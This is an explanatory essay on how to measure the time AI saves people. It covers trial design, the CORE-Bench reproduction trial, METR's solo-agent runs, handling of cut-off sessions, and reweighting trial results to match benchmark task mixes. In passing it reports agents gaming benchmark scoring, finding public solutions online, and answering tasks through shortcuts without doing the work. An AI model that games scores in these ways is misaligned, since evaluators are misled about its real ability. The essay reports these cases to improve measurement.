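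**Code reviewers** can bias working time if they demand more changes to code they know came from an AI. In METR's first trial, developers spent an average of 6 minutes more on changes after review when AI was allowed. Even if suspicious reviewers caused all 6 extra minutes, that would explain less than a fifth of the 34-minute gap between the two conditions' raw averages. In a company, a colleague could remove any mention of AI before the review, but this is harder in an open-source project that requires contributors to disclose AI use.

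Analysts make many small decisions that can favour the result they expect. In METR's exit interviews, for example, staff went through each developer's records and confirmed corrections to the data. An interviewer who expects AI to save time may question a surprisingly long AI-allowed task more readily than an equally long AI-disallowed one. To reduce this bias, staff could work from records that don't show the condition, and analysts could label the conditions A and B until they have decided which data to exclude and how to analyse the rest.

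Researchers can only partly hide **the hypothesis**. Participants will guess that a study is about AI when they are randomly allowed or forbidden to use it. Researchers can still avoid suggesting that they expect a speed-up, and can describe the study as being about how developers work. But they have to tell participants enough for informed consent, including that participants will lose access to AI for some tasks.

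### Is expectation a distortion or part of using AI?

Some of the effects that blinding would remove also occur outside trials. Paskov and colleagues write that researchers can treat people's expectations of AI either as a distortion to minimise or control for, or as part of real use, since people also bring their hopes and doubts about AI to their everyday work.

Whether a trial should try to remove the effect of expectations depends on its purpose. A company deciding whether to buy a coding assistant wants to know what its developers will do with it, including any overconfidence. A trial meant to measure a model's capability should try to remove the effect of the model's reputation. Expectations also make trials harder to compare, because developers may use the same tool differently when researchers present it as a breakthrough than when it is one of several programs on their computer.

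Researchers can measure the effect of expectations by varying them at random. Lijo did this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs. When the instructions understated the drafts' error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. An AI reviewer's response is weak evidence of how strongly people would react, but a trial with developers could use a similar design, giving everyone the same assistant and telling only a random half how often it makes mistakes on that kind of task. If the informed half work more slowly but leave fewer errors, the others are saving some of their time by trusting the tool too much.

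## What is learned when people and AI agents are tested on the same tasks?

Readers can infer little about a trial's result from a benchmark score, or vice versa, unless the tasks are similar. Nadgir and colleagues took a benchmark that agents had nearly mastered and ran a trial of people on the same kind of work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes the reverse, in which an agent worked alone on tasks from METR's own trial.

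### The CORE-Bench trial

The agent that people later used in the trial, Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 at the "extra high" setting, solved all but one of the 39 tasks in the corrected version of CORE-Bench.

The five participants, all coauthors of the study, had master's degrees in data science and experience reproducing published results. The paper reports no payment. Ten of the 20 papers had won awards at machine learning conferences, and the other ten were social science papers from the records of the Institute for Replication, which checks published research. The team picked one result to reproduce from each paper, such as a coefficient of −0.108 in a study of attitudes to a carbon tax.

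The team randomized sessions, each of which was one person's attempt at one paper. Everyone attempted five papers with AI and five without, in a random order. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with AI and at least one without. Nobody attempted a paper they had come across while helping to choose the papers. The analysis can therefore compare times with and without AI on the same paper, although those times come from different people. That comparison was impossible in METR's first trial, where only one developer did each task.

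The model is

log T = α + β·M + paper + person + ε,

where T is the length of the session and M is 1 if the person worked without AI. The "paper" and "person" terms allow for hard papers and slow people. The estimate of β is 0.7485, so sessions without AI lasted e^0.7485 = 2.11 times as long, which is a time ratio of 0.47.

Nadgir and colleagues give a standard error of 0.092 but no interval. They clustered the standard errors by person, and with only five people the estimate of the standard error is uncertain, so the usual margin of about two standard errors is too narrow. With the 3.7 degrees of freedom they report, the 95% interval for the time ratio is about 0.36 to 0.62, compared with 0.40 to 0.57 under the usual margin. Even the upper end of the wider interval is a time saving of 38%.

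A script recorded when each session began and ended. Participants then subtracted breaks and added time for any analysis they did afterwards, so the outcome is roughly elapsed time, including waiting. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did all the work once the person had started it, so AI probably reduced the time participants spent paying attention to the task by much more than half.

Waiting for computations to finish also limits how much time an agent can save. Suppose a reproduction takes 100 minutes by hand, including 30 minutes of computing that the agent can't shorten. If the agent cuts the other 70 minutes by three quarters, the session still takes 47.5 minutes. That is just under half as long as by hand, which is close to the ratio in the trial.

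The instructions describe breaks as time away from the keyboard, which is ambiguous when an agent keeps working. One person might subtract the half hour she spent at lunch while the agent installed software, and another might not. Subtracting that time makes the sessions with AI look shorter than they were. Others should be able to check how often this happened using the published session logs.

The time saving doesn't seem to have come at the cost of worse results.

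| Outcome | Sessions with AI | Sessions without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the published result | 15 | 11 |
| Match within the allowed tolerance | 3 | 4 |
| No match, for reasons other than time | 7 | 5 |
| Stopped at the three-hour limit | 0 | 5 |

Among sessions that ended before the limit, 72% of those with AI and 75% of those without it reproduced the result. As in the replication games, reproducing a result doesn't show that the code is free of errors.

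The 72% success rate with AI is well below the agent's 97% on CORE-Bench. Part of the difference is that CORE-Bench contains only papers that someone has already reproduced, while nobody in the trial reproduced the chosen result for two of the 20 papers. But those two papers can account for at most four of the seven failures with AI, so at least three failures were on papers whose chosen result was reproduced in another session.

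### How closely the trial's papers match the benchmark

| | CORE-Bench | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39 tasks | 20 papers |
| Fields | 16 medical, 13 computer science, 10 social science | 10 machine learning, 10 social science |
| Source of code and data | One tidy package per paper | The paper's own repository and data links |
| Known to be reproducible | Yes | Unknown for machine learning; two social science papers had known problems |
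| Time limit for this agent or session | 45 minutes | 3 hours |

Both cases involve installing old software, finding the right script, running it and reporting a value. The trial's papers are less tidy, which could affect the result in either direction. Difficult set-up gives an agent more time to save, and participants said the agent helped set up the software in all 25 sessions. But less tidy papers also give it more ways to fail.

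People had to step in during six sessions. In one, the agent ran models with the settings in the code repository instead of those in the paper, until the researcher corrected it. In another, it worked out that training 40 models from scratch would take over ten days and stopped to ask what to do, which it could not have done in a benchmark that scores unaided work. The researcher agreed to use the paper's already trained models.

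The largest mismatch is medical science, which makes up 41% of the benchmark and none of the trial. The field may affect the agent's performance less than people's. Nadgir and colleagues also tested the same agent on 19 tasks, mostly from physics and engineering, and it got all of them right. Nobody measured how long people take on those tasks or on the medical ones, so adjusting the trial's result to the benchmark's mix of fields would require further assumptions.

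Comparing a trial with a benchmark also requires a score for the same software that the trial used. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning got 95% of the tasks right in Codex CLI but only 51% in CORE-Agent, another program for running models as agents. The score also depends on the quality of the benchmark. In the earlier version of CORE-Bench, 15 of the 45 tasks contained errors, and an agent could answer 20 of the 45 without reproducing anything. Such shortcuts raise the score without helping a researcher. For example, one task asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours.

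### Sessions that run out of time

Participants abandoned a session if they had no result after three hours. This happened in five of the 25 sessions without AI and in none with it. The times for those five sessions are right-censored, meaning that the work would have taken at least three hours but we don't know how much longer. Nadgir and colleagues point out that they did not correct for this, so they probably underestimate the time AI saved.

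Suppose ten people work without AI under a time limit. Eight finish in an average of 90 minutes, and the other two, who would have needed 300 minutes each, run out of time. With AI, everyone finishes, in an average of 50 minutes.

| Treatment of the two unfinished sessions | Average without AI | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| True times, which nobody observed | 132 min | 62% |
| Count each as 180 minutes | 108 min | 54% |
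| Leave them out | 90 min | 44% |

Leaving out unfinished sessions is the worst choice, because it removes exactly the work that took longest without AI.

The time limit probably caused only a modest error in the actual trial. If the five unfinished sessions had each taken 300 minutes, the average log time without AI would rise by 0.2 × log(300/180) = 0.10, and the time ratio would fall from 0.47 to about 0.43. If they had each taken 600 minutes, the ratio would fall to about 0.37. These figures ignore which papers the sessions involved, but they show that the limit matters less than the small number of participants.

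Several standard methods deal with cut-off times:

- **Comparing medians** avoids the problem as long as more than half of the sessions in each condition finish. It says nothing about the longest tasks, where AI may save the most.
- **A Kaplan–Meier curve** shows the share of sessions still unfinished after each minute. The area under it up to the limit is the restricted mean, the average time spent within the first three hours. In the example, this is the 108 minutes, which is a correct figure as long as nobody presents it as the full time.
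- **An accelerated failure time model** is a regression on log time that uses an unfinished session only as evidence that the work takes longer than 180 minutes. It estimates the time ratio directly, but has to assume a shape for the distribution of times beyond the limit.
- **A Cox model** compares how quickly unfinished sessions finish in the two conditions. It doesn't assume a particular distribution, but its result is a ratio of finishing rates and can't in general be converted to a time ratio.

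For a trial like this one, an accelerated failure time model with the same "paper" and "person" terms would be the natural choice, with the restricted mean as a check.

All of these methods assume that the cut-off gives no information about how much work remained, except that the session had lasted that long. A fixed limit satisfies this assumption, but the assumption fails when someone gives up after 70 minutes because she is stuck, since she would probably have needed longer than others still working at that point. In the trial, 12 sessions ended without a match for reasons other than the limit, seven with AI and five without. The regression treats their lengths like any others, so it estimates the time until a session ended. This isn't always the time until someone reproduced the result, which doesn't exist for a paper whose code is missing an essential part.

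A longer time limit reduces the problem but costs more. It is cheaper to pick a few unfinished sessions at random and ask those participants to continue. Two or three would at least show whether the missing completion times are closer to four hours or ten.

### An agent alone on issues from METR's trial

METR took 18 issues from two of the projects in its early-2025 trial. The projects' own developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that most developers in the trial had used, made unaided attempts at each issue. Researchers scored its code with the original developer's tests, which the agent hadn't seen.

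The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff also reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues by hand. Four of these attempts had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge. Those four all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't implement the core function correctly.

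The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to get an agent's change ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. By this estimate, an agent that never finished an issue could still have saved time, because repairing its draft would take 42 minutes instead of the 78 that the issue took originally, a ratio of 0.54.

The trial found a slowdown of 19% with similar models. An issue of this length would then take about 93 minutes, so instructing the agent, waiting for it, reading its code and dealing with its worst drafts would have to take 51 minutes on top of the estimated repair time. That is hard to believe, since screen recordings show that developers spent only about 13% of their time waiting for AI and reviewing or cleaning up its output. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the repair estimates are too low. The reviewers could see the finished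 human solution, which they hadn't written themselves, and METR calls their estimates very rough. Developers in the trial also often used AI for parts of an issue rather than the whole issue.

A drawback of using tasks from a finished trial is that the answers may already be public. METR had to exclude several runs in which the agent found the developer's own solution online. The issues METR selected also had thorough tests, and may have had clearer instructions than the rest. Both projects have strict standards, so the same drafts might have been good enough for other projects.

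In a later METR experiment, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers replaced METR's staff as reviewers. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their projects and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which changes came from people. The AI-written changes were written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that scores code with automatic tests.

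Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. This baseline is the best feature of the design, because without it every rejection of AI code would have counted against the AI, even where maintainers simply disagree. METR divided the AI's acceptance rates by 68%, and after this correction maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The correction reduced the average gap between the test score and the acceptance rate from 35 to 24 percentage points.

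The models' apparent ability depended heavily on how their work was judged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing issues that take a person about 50 minutes if automatic tests decided what counted as complete. When maintainers decided instead, it had the same chance only on issues that take about 8 minutes. Both estimates are rough because most issues in the benchmark are short.

The models might have done better under other conditions. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises. The newest model tested was from 2025. METR says the result makes the slowdown in its first trial slightly less surprising, and "slightly" seems right. The acceptance rate doesn't distinguish rejected changes that are useless from those that may need only a few minutes of tidying.

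### Research questions with no answer key

Automatic tests can't grade open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote them to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. One paper was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Since neither paper was public, the agents couldn't look up the findings.

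Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. The authors still clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents' main weakness was deciding what to do next. Both proposed hypotheses much like the authors' early ideas, then discarded them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly criticized the drafts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems when run on one of the questions, although it spent its whole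 budget in just over two days.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach because they had answered the questions themselves. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking it unlikely that AI will soon begin to improve itself and become a runaway superintelligence. The scores were so low that bias probably didn't decide the outcome, but two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail on other questions.

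The comparison with people is also uneven, because the papers took months of work and far more computing than the agents used, and no researcher attempted either question in six days. The experiment shows that the agents fell short of publishable research, but not that a person would have done better with the same time and money.

It also doesn't measure how much the agents could help a researcher. Suppose a project takes 400 hours, 250 of them engineering. If an agent takes over 200 hours of the engineering and needs 30 hours of supervision, the researcher spends 230 hours, a time ratio of 0.58. The same agent might get every paper rejected when it works alone, because it chooses the wrong experiments. Some help of this kind is plausible, because the experts were impressed by the literature reviews and the experiments, and found a few minor results interesting.

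### Why solo success and uplift differ

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, includes a simple formula for turning an agent's success rate into an expert's working time. The expert gets a draft from the model, reviews it and redoes the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)·H.

M is the time the model takes, R is the time review takes, w is the share of drafts that are good enough, and H is the time the expert needs to do the task by hand.

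Lijo reports that on part of the benchmark, an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 to review a draft. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, and graders prefer its work to the expert's 39% of the time. The model alone is about 90 times as fast as the expert. But an expert who reviews its draft, and redoes the task by hand if the draft fails, would take an expected 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, a time ratio of 0.89. If the expert asked for a new draft after each failure instead, the ratio would fall to 0.72.

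Even if a model always succeeded, the ratio would be 0.28, because someone would still have to review its work. If it succeeded less than 28% of the time, using it once on every task would take longer than working by hand.

Lijo objects that these results depend heavily on how long a failed draft takes to fix. If the expert could fix every failure instantly, the ratio would be 0.28 even with a 39% success rate, so the true figure could be anywhere between 0.28 and 0.89. Counting only preferred drafts as good enough is also strict, since a draft can be slightly worse than the expert's work and still be acceptable. However, the formula may overstate the benefit of AI in another way, because it assumes that reviewers catch every error.

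Replacing H in the last term with the time needed to repair a failed draft makes the formula more general. The table applies it to four invented cases, with times in minutes.

| Case | By hand | Instruct and check | Agent's success rate alone | Repair after a failure | Expected time with AI | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, easy to check | 120 | 20 | 95% | 120 | 26 | 0.22 |
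| Fast expert, same task | 25 | 20 | 95% | 25 | 21 | 0.85 |
| Checking is nearly as slow as doing | 120 | 115 | 95% | 120 | 121 | 1.01 |
| Every draft needs some repair | 120 | 20 | 0% | 40 | 60 | 0.50 |

The agent has the same excellent score in the first three cases, but the time it saves ranges from nearly four fifths to none. In the last case, it scores zero but still cuts the time in half.

The CORE-Bench trial most resembles the first case. The participants had never seen the papers' code, and checking was unusually quick because the right number was already in the published paper. A researcher who uses an agent to produce a new result has no such number to compare it with. The developers in METR's first trial, who worked on their own projects, were closer to the second case.

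The formula doesn't account for the fact that people can skip the agent on some tasks, do other work while it runs, or redirect it when it makes a mistake, as participants did in a few CORE-Bench sessions. If people judge well when to rely on the agent, it is more useful than one would expect from its success rate.

A trial could test directly whether AI saves more time on tasks that the agent can finish by itself. Researchers would run the agent alone on every task several times before the participants begin, and would not show them the results. The comparison requires tasks that the agent completes about half of the time. On CORE-Bench, the agent missed one task in 39, which would leave almost no failures to compare with the successes.

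## How can a trial's result be carried over to a benchmark's mix of tasks?

A trial's time ratio depends on its mix of tasks. If AI saves little time on short tasks and a lot on long ones, a trial with mostly short tasks will find a smaller saving than people would get on a benchmark with mostly long ones. Researchers can correct for this by reweighting, which means estimating the time ratio for each kind of task and then averaging the ratios, with each weighted by that kind's share of the benchmark.

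### Reweighting step by step

1. Describe the tasks in the trial and the benchmark by the same features: how long they take without AI, how familiar people are with the material, how clear the goal is and how graders score the work.
2. Sort the tasks into groups by these features, and estimate the time ratio within each group from the trial.
3. Work out what share of the benchmark's total working time without AI falls into each group.
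4. Multiply each group's time ratio by its share and add up the results.

The invented example below uses only one feature, length.

| Time without AI | Time ratio | Share of trial's no-AI hours | Share of benchmark's no-AI hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (half an hour) | 0.9 | 60% | 20% |
| Medium (2 hours) | 0.7 | 30% | 30% |
| Long (10 hours) | 0.5 | 10% | 50% |

With the trial's task shares, the ratio is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.80, a saving of 20%. With the benchmark's shares, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.64, a saving of 36%. The AI and the people are the same in both calculations.

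The weights have to be shares of hours, not of tasks. In this example, 100 hours of benchmark work consist of 40 short tasks, 15 medium ones and 5 long ones. Weighting by the number of tasks would give the long tasks a weight of 8% instead of 50%, and the calculated saving would be only 18%.

Researchers also have to sort the trial's tasks by a forecast of their length made before random assignment, not by the time people took. Suppose a task takes five hours without AI and two and a half with it. If "long" means more than four hours, sorting by actual time would put the task in the long group when AI is disallowed and in the medium group when it is allowed. Researchers would then be comparing different kinds of task within each group.

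### Reweighting costs precision

A trial with 240 tasks in the proportions above would have about 212 short tasks, 26 medium ones and 2 long ones, so the two long tasks would get half of the benchmark's weight. If log times within a group have a standard deviation of 0.64, roughly what remained in METR's first trial after the adjustment for forecasts, the trial's own ratio of 0.80 would have a standard error of 0.08. The reweighted ratio of 0.64 would have a standard error of 0.23, which would make it nearly useless.

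A different allocation of the same 240 tasks gives a much better answer, but the long tasks are expensive.

| Short, medium and long tasks | Working hours to pay for | Standard error of the benchmark ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 212, 26 and 2 | 160 | 0.23 |
| 120, 75 and 45 | 520 | 0.06 |
| 80, 80 and 80 | 770 | 0.05 |

The middle row is probably the best tradeoff. Moving from there to equal groups takes 50% more hours and hardly improves the estimate.

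Each added feature splits the data into smaller groups. With three levels of length and two levels of each of the other three features, there are 24 groups. METR's 246 tasks would average about ten per group, and a group's time ratio would have a standard error of around 0.4 on the log scale. Becker and colleagues warn that their trial was too small for comparisons among many subsets of the data. Researchers can leave out any feature that doesn't change the time ratio or whose shares are the same in the trial and the benchmark. They can also fit one regression in which each feature shifts the effect of AI separately. This needs fewer tasks than estimating the 24 groups separately, but it assumes that the shifts add up.

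### When the method fails

Reweighting assumes that, within each group, AI saves the same proportion of time on the benchmark's tasks as on the trial's. Grouping tasks by length alone is unlikely to make this true. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen than for software tasks. It also mentions a benchmark of freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly follow the hours it takes, and a model's success. These results are about agents working alone, but the help people get from AI probably varies between such tasks too.

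The length groups also need to be chosen carefully. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily with the logarithm of human time beyond that. This is a reason to split tasks over half an hour into several groups. Shorter tasks may also need more than one group, because uplift can vary a lot even where the AI's success doesn't. If explaining a task to the AI and checking the answer takes five minutes, the time ratio is at least 2.5 for a two-minute task but could be as low as 0.17 for a 30-minute one.

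The trial must also contain some tasks from every group in the benchmark. METR's first trial limited tasks to about two hours, so it provides no evidence about tasks that take a day. Such tasks can make up most of a benchmark's hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons, 31 of the 228 tasks (14%) took eight hours or more, for a total of at least 248 hours. If the other tasks averaged one hour each, these 31 would account for at least 56% of the benchmark's hours.

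The gap is likely to widen, because benchmark developers have to add longer tasks as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

When a trial leaves out one group of tasks, the benchmark's ratio can only be given as a range. Suppose the trial in the example had no long tasks. The short and medium groups contribute 0.18 + 0.21 = 0.39 to the benchmark's ratio, and the long group contributes half of its unknown ratio. If that unknown ratio could be anything from 0.1 to 1.2, the total lies between 0.44 and 0.99. Nothing in the trial would support extending the trend from 0.9 for short tasks and 0.7 for medium tasks to 0.5 for long ones. AI might help more with long tasks because there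 is more work to hand over, or less because mistakes accumulate.

Reweighting adjusts only for the tasks, so the people, the AI tools and the setting still have to match. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to state the population, task, organisational context and AI system for which they intend a result to hold, and what further evidence would extend it. Combining a benchmark score for this month's model with a trial of last year's model would require an assumption about how much the newer model adds.

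Reweighting also cannot correct the kind of selection that *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported for METR's second trial. If developers withhold the long tasks that AI would speed up most, the long tasks left in the trial are those on which AI helps less. Giving them more weight corrects the number of hours spent on long tasks but leaves the time ratio too high. Reweighting can compensate when tasks are scarce for some other reason, such as a limit on paid hours, as long as a few remain in the trial.

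### Whose hours does a benchmark count?

A task that a benchmark lists as two hours long may not take two hours for the people in a trial. METR's time-horizon tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning; HCAST, a larger collection of software tasks; and a group of shorter software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how most of them were timed. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do a task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.

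The people METR times have never seen the task's code or data before. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take to do equivalent work in their daily job. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* describes a small experiment in which outside testers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve issues from one of METR's own code repositories. At that ratio, a task that takes a maintainer 20 minutes would take an outside tester 100 to 360 minutes.

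This matters for reweighting because the trial and the benchmark may use the same labels for different tasks. Suppose the benchmark in the example took its lengths from outside testers, and the trial's participants are maintainers who would be five times as fast. The maintainers would finish the benchmark's half-hour, two-hour and ten-hour tasks in 6 minutes, 24 minutes and two hours. Classified by the maintainers' times, half of the benchmark's hours are in short tasks and half are in medium ones, so the ratio is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80, and the saving falls from 36% to 20%. This calculation still assumes that a six-minute task has the same ratio as a half-hour one, which is doubtful.

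Researchers should therefore decide whose uplift they want to know before reweighting. To estimate it for maintainers, they need to know roughly how long maintainers would take on the benchmark's tasks. Estimating it for new hires requires a trial with new hires, because no adjustment to the benchmark's task lengths will show how AI affects people who weren't in the trial.

Smaller conventions also affect the hours. If two testers finish a task in 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is 120 and the ordinary average is 150. METR says that using ordinary averages would raise its times by about 25%. The ordinary average is right for reweighting, because the shares come from adding up hours. METR also leaves out failed attempts, often because people failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But if a third tester gives up on the same task after five hours, that is some evidence that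 the task takes longer than 150 minutes.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such choices matter. Counting failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If human times were systematically off by the typical difference between testers, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the horizons' estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

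METR's human times therefore seem good enough for tracking progress, which is what METR collected them for. Reweighting requires more accuracy. If every time is wrong by the same factor, the shares of hours don't change, but some tasks move into the wrong group. If the error grows with length, the shares are wrong too. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger testers may have worked on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and give them too little weight. The longer tasks also have the least reliable hours, despite getting the most weight, because according to METR's note most of them had only estimates at the time and no human attempts.

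### Designing the trial around the benchmark

It is better to design the trial and the benchmark comparison together. The researchers would divide the benchmark into strata (groups defined by length, field and type of scoring) and then draw tasks at random within each stratum. They could use the benchmark's own tasks or collect new ones with the same features. To avoid hand-picking papers for their reproduction trial, Nadgir and colleagues gave each person choosing papers a random subset in random order. Each person checked the papers one by one against the criteria and stopped on reaching the required number. The trial still wasn't matched to the benchmark, because it used different papers.

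Researchers should also randomize tasks within each stratum. If a stratum has ten tasks and they flip a coin for each, there is an 11% chance of a split of eight to two or worse. They can avoid this by randomly choosing five of the ten to be AI-allowed. When several people attempt each task, at least one should do it with AI and at least one without.

The agent would then attempt every task alone, using the same model and software as the participants. In its time-horizon tests, METR makes six attempts per task and then looks for attempts where the agent gamed the scoring. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, which is short compared with the human part of a trial. Six attempts give only a rough estimate of the agent's success rate on a single task. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 20 percentage points.

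The same graders should assess the work of people alone, people with AI and the agent, without knowing who produced it, and any automatic tests should apply to all three. Limits are harder to equalise because an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. A sensible rule is to let the agent work until it has had as long as the participants or has spent a fixed budget, and to record which limit stopped it. Otherwise, a failure may only mean that the agent had less time.

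METR says in its note that converting time horizons into a research speedup requires knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand, for tasks of different lengths. A matched trial could collect these remaining data from participants' screens or tool logs, for the same tasks on which the agent's success is known. METR's pilot on a fixed research task already has part of this design, but one task can't show how uplift varies with the agent's success.

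### How many tasks would it take?

To relate uplift to the agent's success, the researchers could fit

log T = α + δ·log F + λ·p + β·A + γ·A·p + ε,

where T is the time taken, F is the forecast time without AI, A is 1 if AI is allowed and p is the share of the agent's solo attempts that succeeded. The time ratio is e^β on tasks the agent never completes alone and e^(β+γ) on tasks it always completes. If β is 0 and γ is −0.69, the ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.5 as the agent's success rises from 0% to 100%.

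For an 80% chance of detecting γ at the usual 5% level, with one attempt per task and half of the tasks in each condition, the number of tasks is roughly

n = 7.84 × (4s² + 2τ²) / (σ²γ²).

Here s is the scatter of log times after adjusting for forecasts, τ is how much the effect of AI varies between tasks for other reasons, and σ is the standard deviation of the agent's success rate across tasks. The estimates below use s = 0.64 and assume τ = 0.4.

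The spread in success, σ, depends on which tasks the researchers choose. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed third averages 50%, σ is about 0.41.

If two people attempt each task, one with AI and one without, the task's difficulty cancels out of the comparison. The standard error that Nadgir and colleagues report for 50 sessions implies that s was about 0.33 in their trial, half its value in METR's trial. This estimate is rough because their trial had only five participants.

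| Design | Sessions needed if the ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.5 | If it falls from 0.9 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task, varied agent success | 190 | 1,460 |
| Two attempts per task, one with AI and one without | 75 | 560 |
| One attempt per task, agent fails on one task in 39 | 1,280 | 9,700 |

Having two people attempt each task is clearly worthwhile, but it is possible only with set tasks, because two developers can't normally make the same change to a project. The last row shows the drawback of using a benchmark that the agent has nearly mastered. METR wrote in January 2026 that its benchmark was nearing that point and lacked longer tasks for testing future models.

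In the second design, with equal numbers of half-hour, two-hour and ten-hour tasks and the time ratios from the first example, 75 sessions would take about 240 hours of work and cost $36,000 at $150 an hour. The 560 sessions would take about 1,800 hours and cost $270,000, not counting any payment for writing the tasks or for grading.

These numbers are probably somewhat low. Six attempts per task measure the agent's success imperfectly, which adds about 8%. A larger problem is that the agent's success is not randomized. It tends to be higher on short, clear tasks, and length and clarity may affect uplift too. To separate the effects of length and success, the regression needs an extra term that lets uplift vary with length. If the two have a correlation of 0.7, adding this term roughly doubles the number of sessions needed. GPT-5's results vary among tasks of similar length, which suggests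 that separating the effects is at least possible.

An estimate of γ would be most useful if it also held for later models, because researchers could then predict uplift from an agent's solo results without running a new trial for each one. They would have to test this with at least one later model, because a new model may raise the success rate without making failed attempts easier to repair, or it may explain its work better and save people time on tasks it already completed.

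### Shared task libraries

Few teams could write and test several hundred tasks on their own, so it makes sense to share them. Standardized task libraries are one of nine practical solutions that Paskov and colleagues drew from their interviews. If several trials used the same tasks, researchers could see whether differences between their results came from the participants and tools. They could also use completion times recorded without AI in earlier trials as forecasts, which would reduce the scatter in a new trial. These records will become harder to replace as fewer people agree to work without AI.

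Besides tasks and average times, a useful library should record whether each attempt succeeded, how long it lasted, how well the person knew the material and which tools were available. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had worked on harder tasks and had to ask METR for the data. With these records, anyone could recalculate the times using ordinary averages, include the failures, or leave out people unlike those in a new trial.

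The main drawback is leakage. Once a task and its solution are public, models may learn them in training and participants may find them online. METR keeps some tasks private and needs model providers that don't retain data from its tests. A library could do the same with some of its tasks, releasing old ones when new ones replace them. It would also need to check regularly for broken tasks. METR estimates that measuring a model's 99% time horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each length group, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. Measuring uplift is less demanding, but a task that nobody can finish still wastes hours of paid work in both conditions.

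### Does matching copy the benchmark's flaws?

One objection is that a trial matched to an unrealistic benchmark will be just as unrealistic. METR describes its time-horizon tasks as much cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. Such tasks can also serve as training material, which AI companies use heavily, so scores tend to overstate performance in ordinary work. Participants who have never seen the code are slow without AI, which makes AI look even more useful. But benchmark developers favour tasks that current models can't do, which has the opposite effect.

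A model can score high on benchmarks and still perform poorly on other tasks. For Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark results.

The result of a trial matched to a benchmark applies only to people doing benchmark-like tasks, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI on a whole job. But without matching, we can't tell whether a disappointing result means that people use AI badly, that the agent is weak at their kind of task, or that the benchmark is unrealistic. It would be a mistake to make the trial more realistic by changing the tasks, the standard of finished work and the participants all at once, because the benchmark score would no longer help explain the result.

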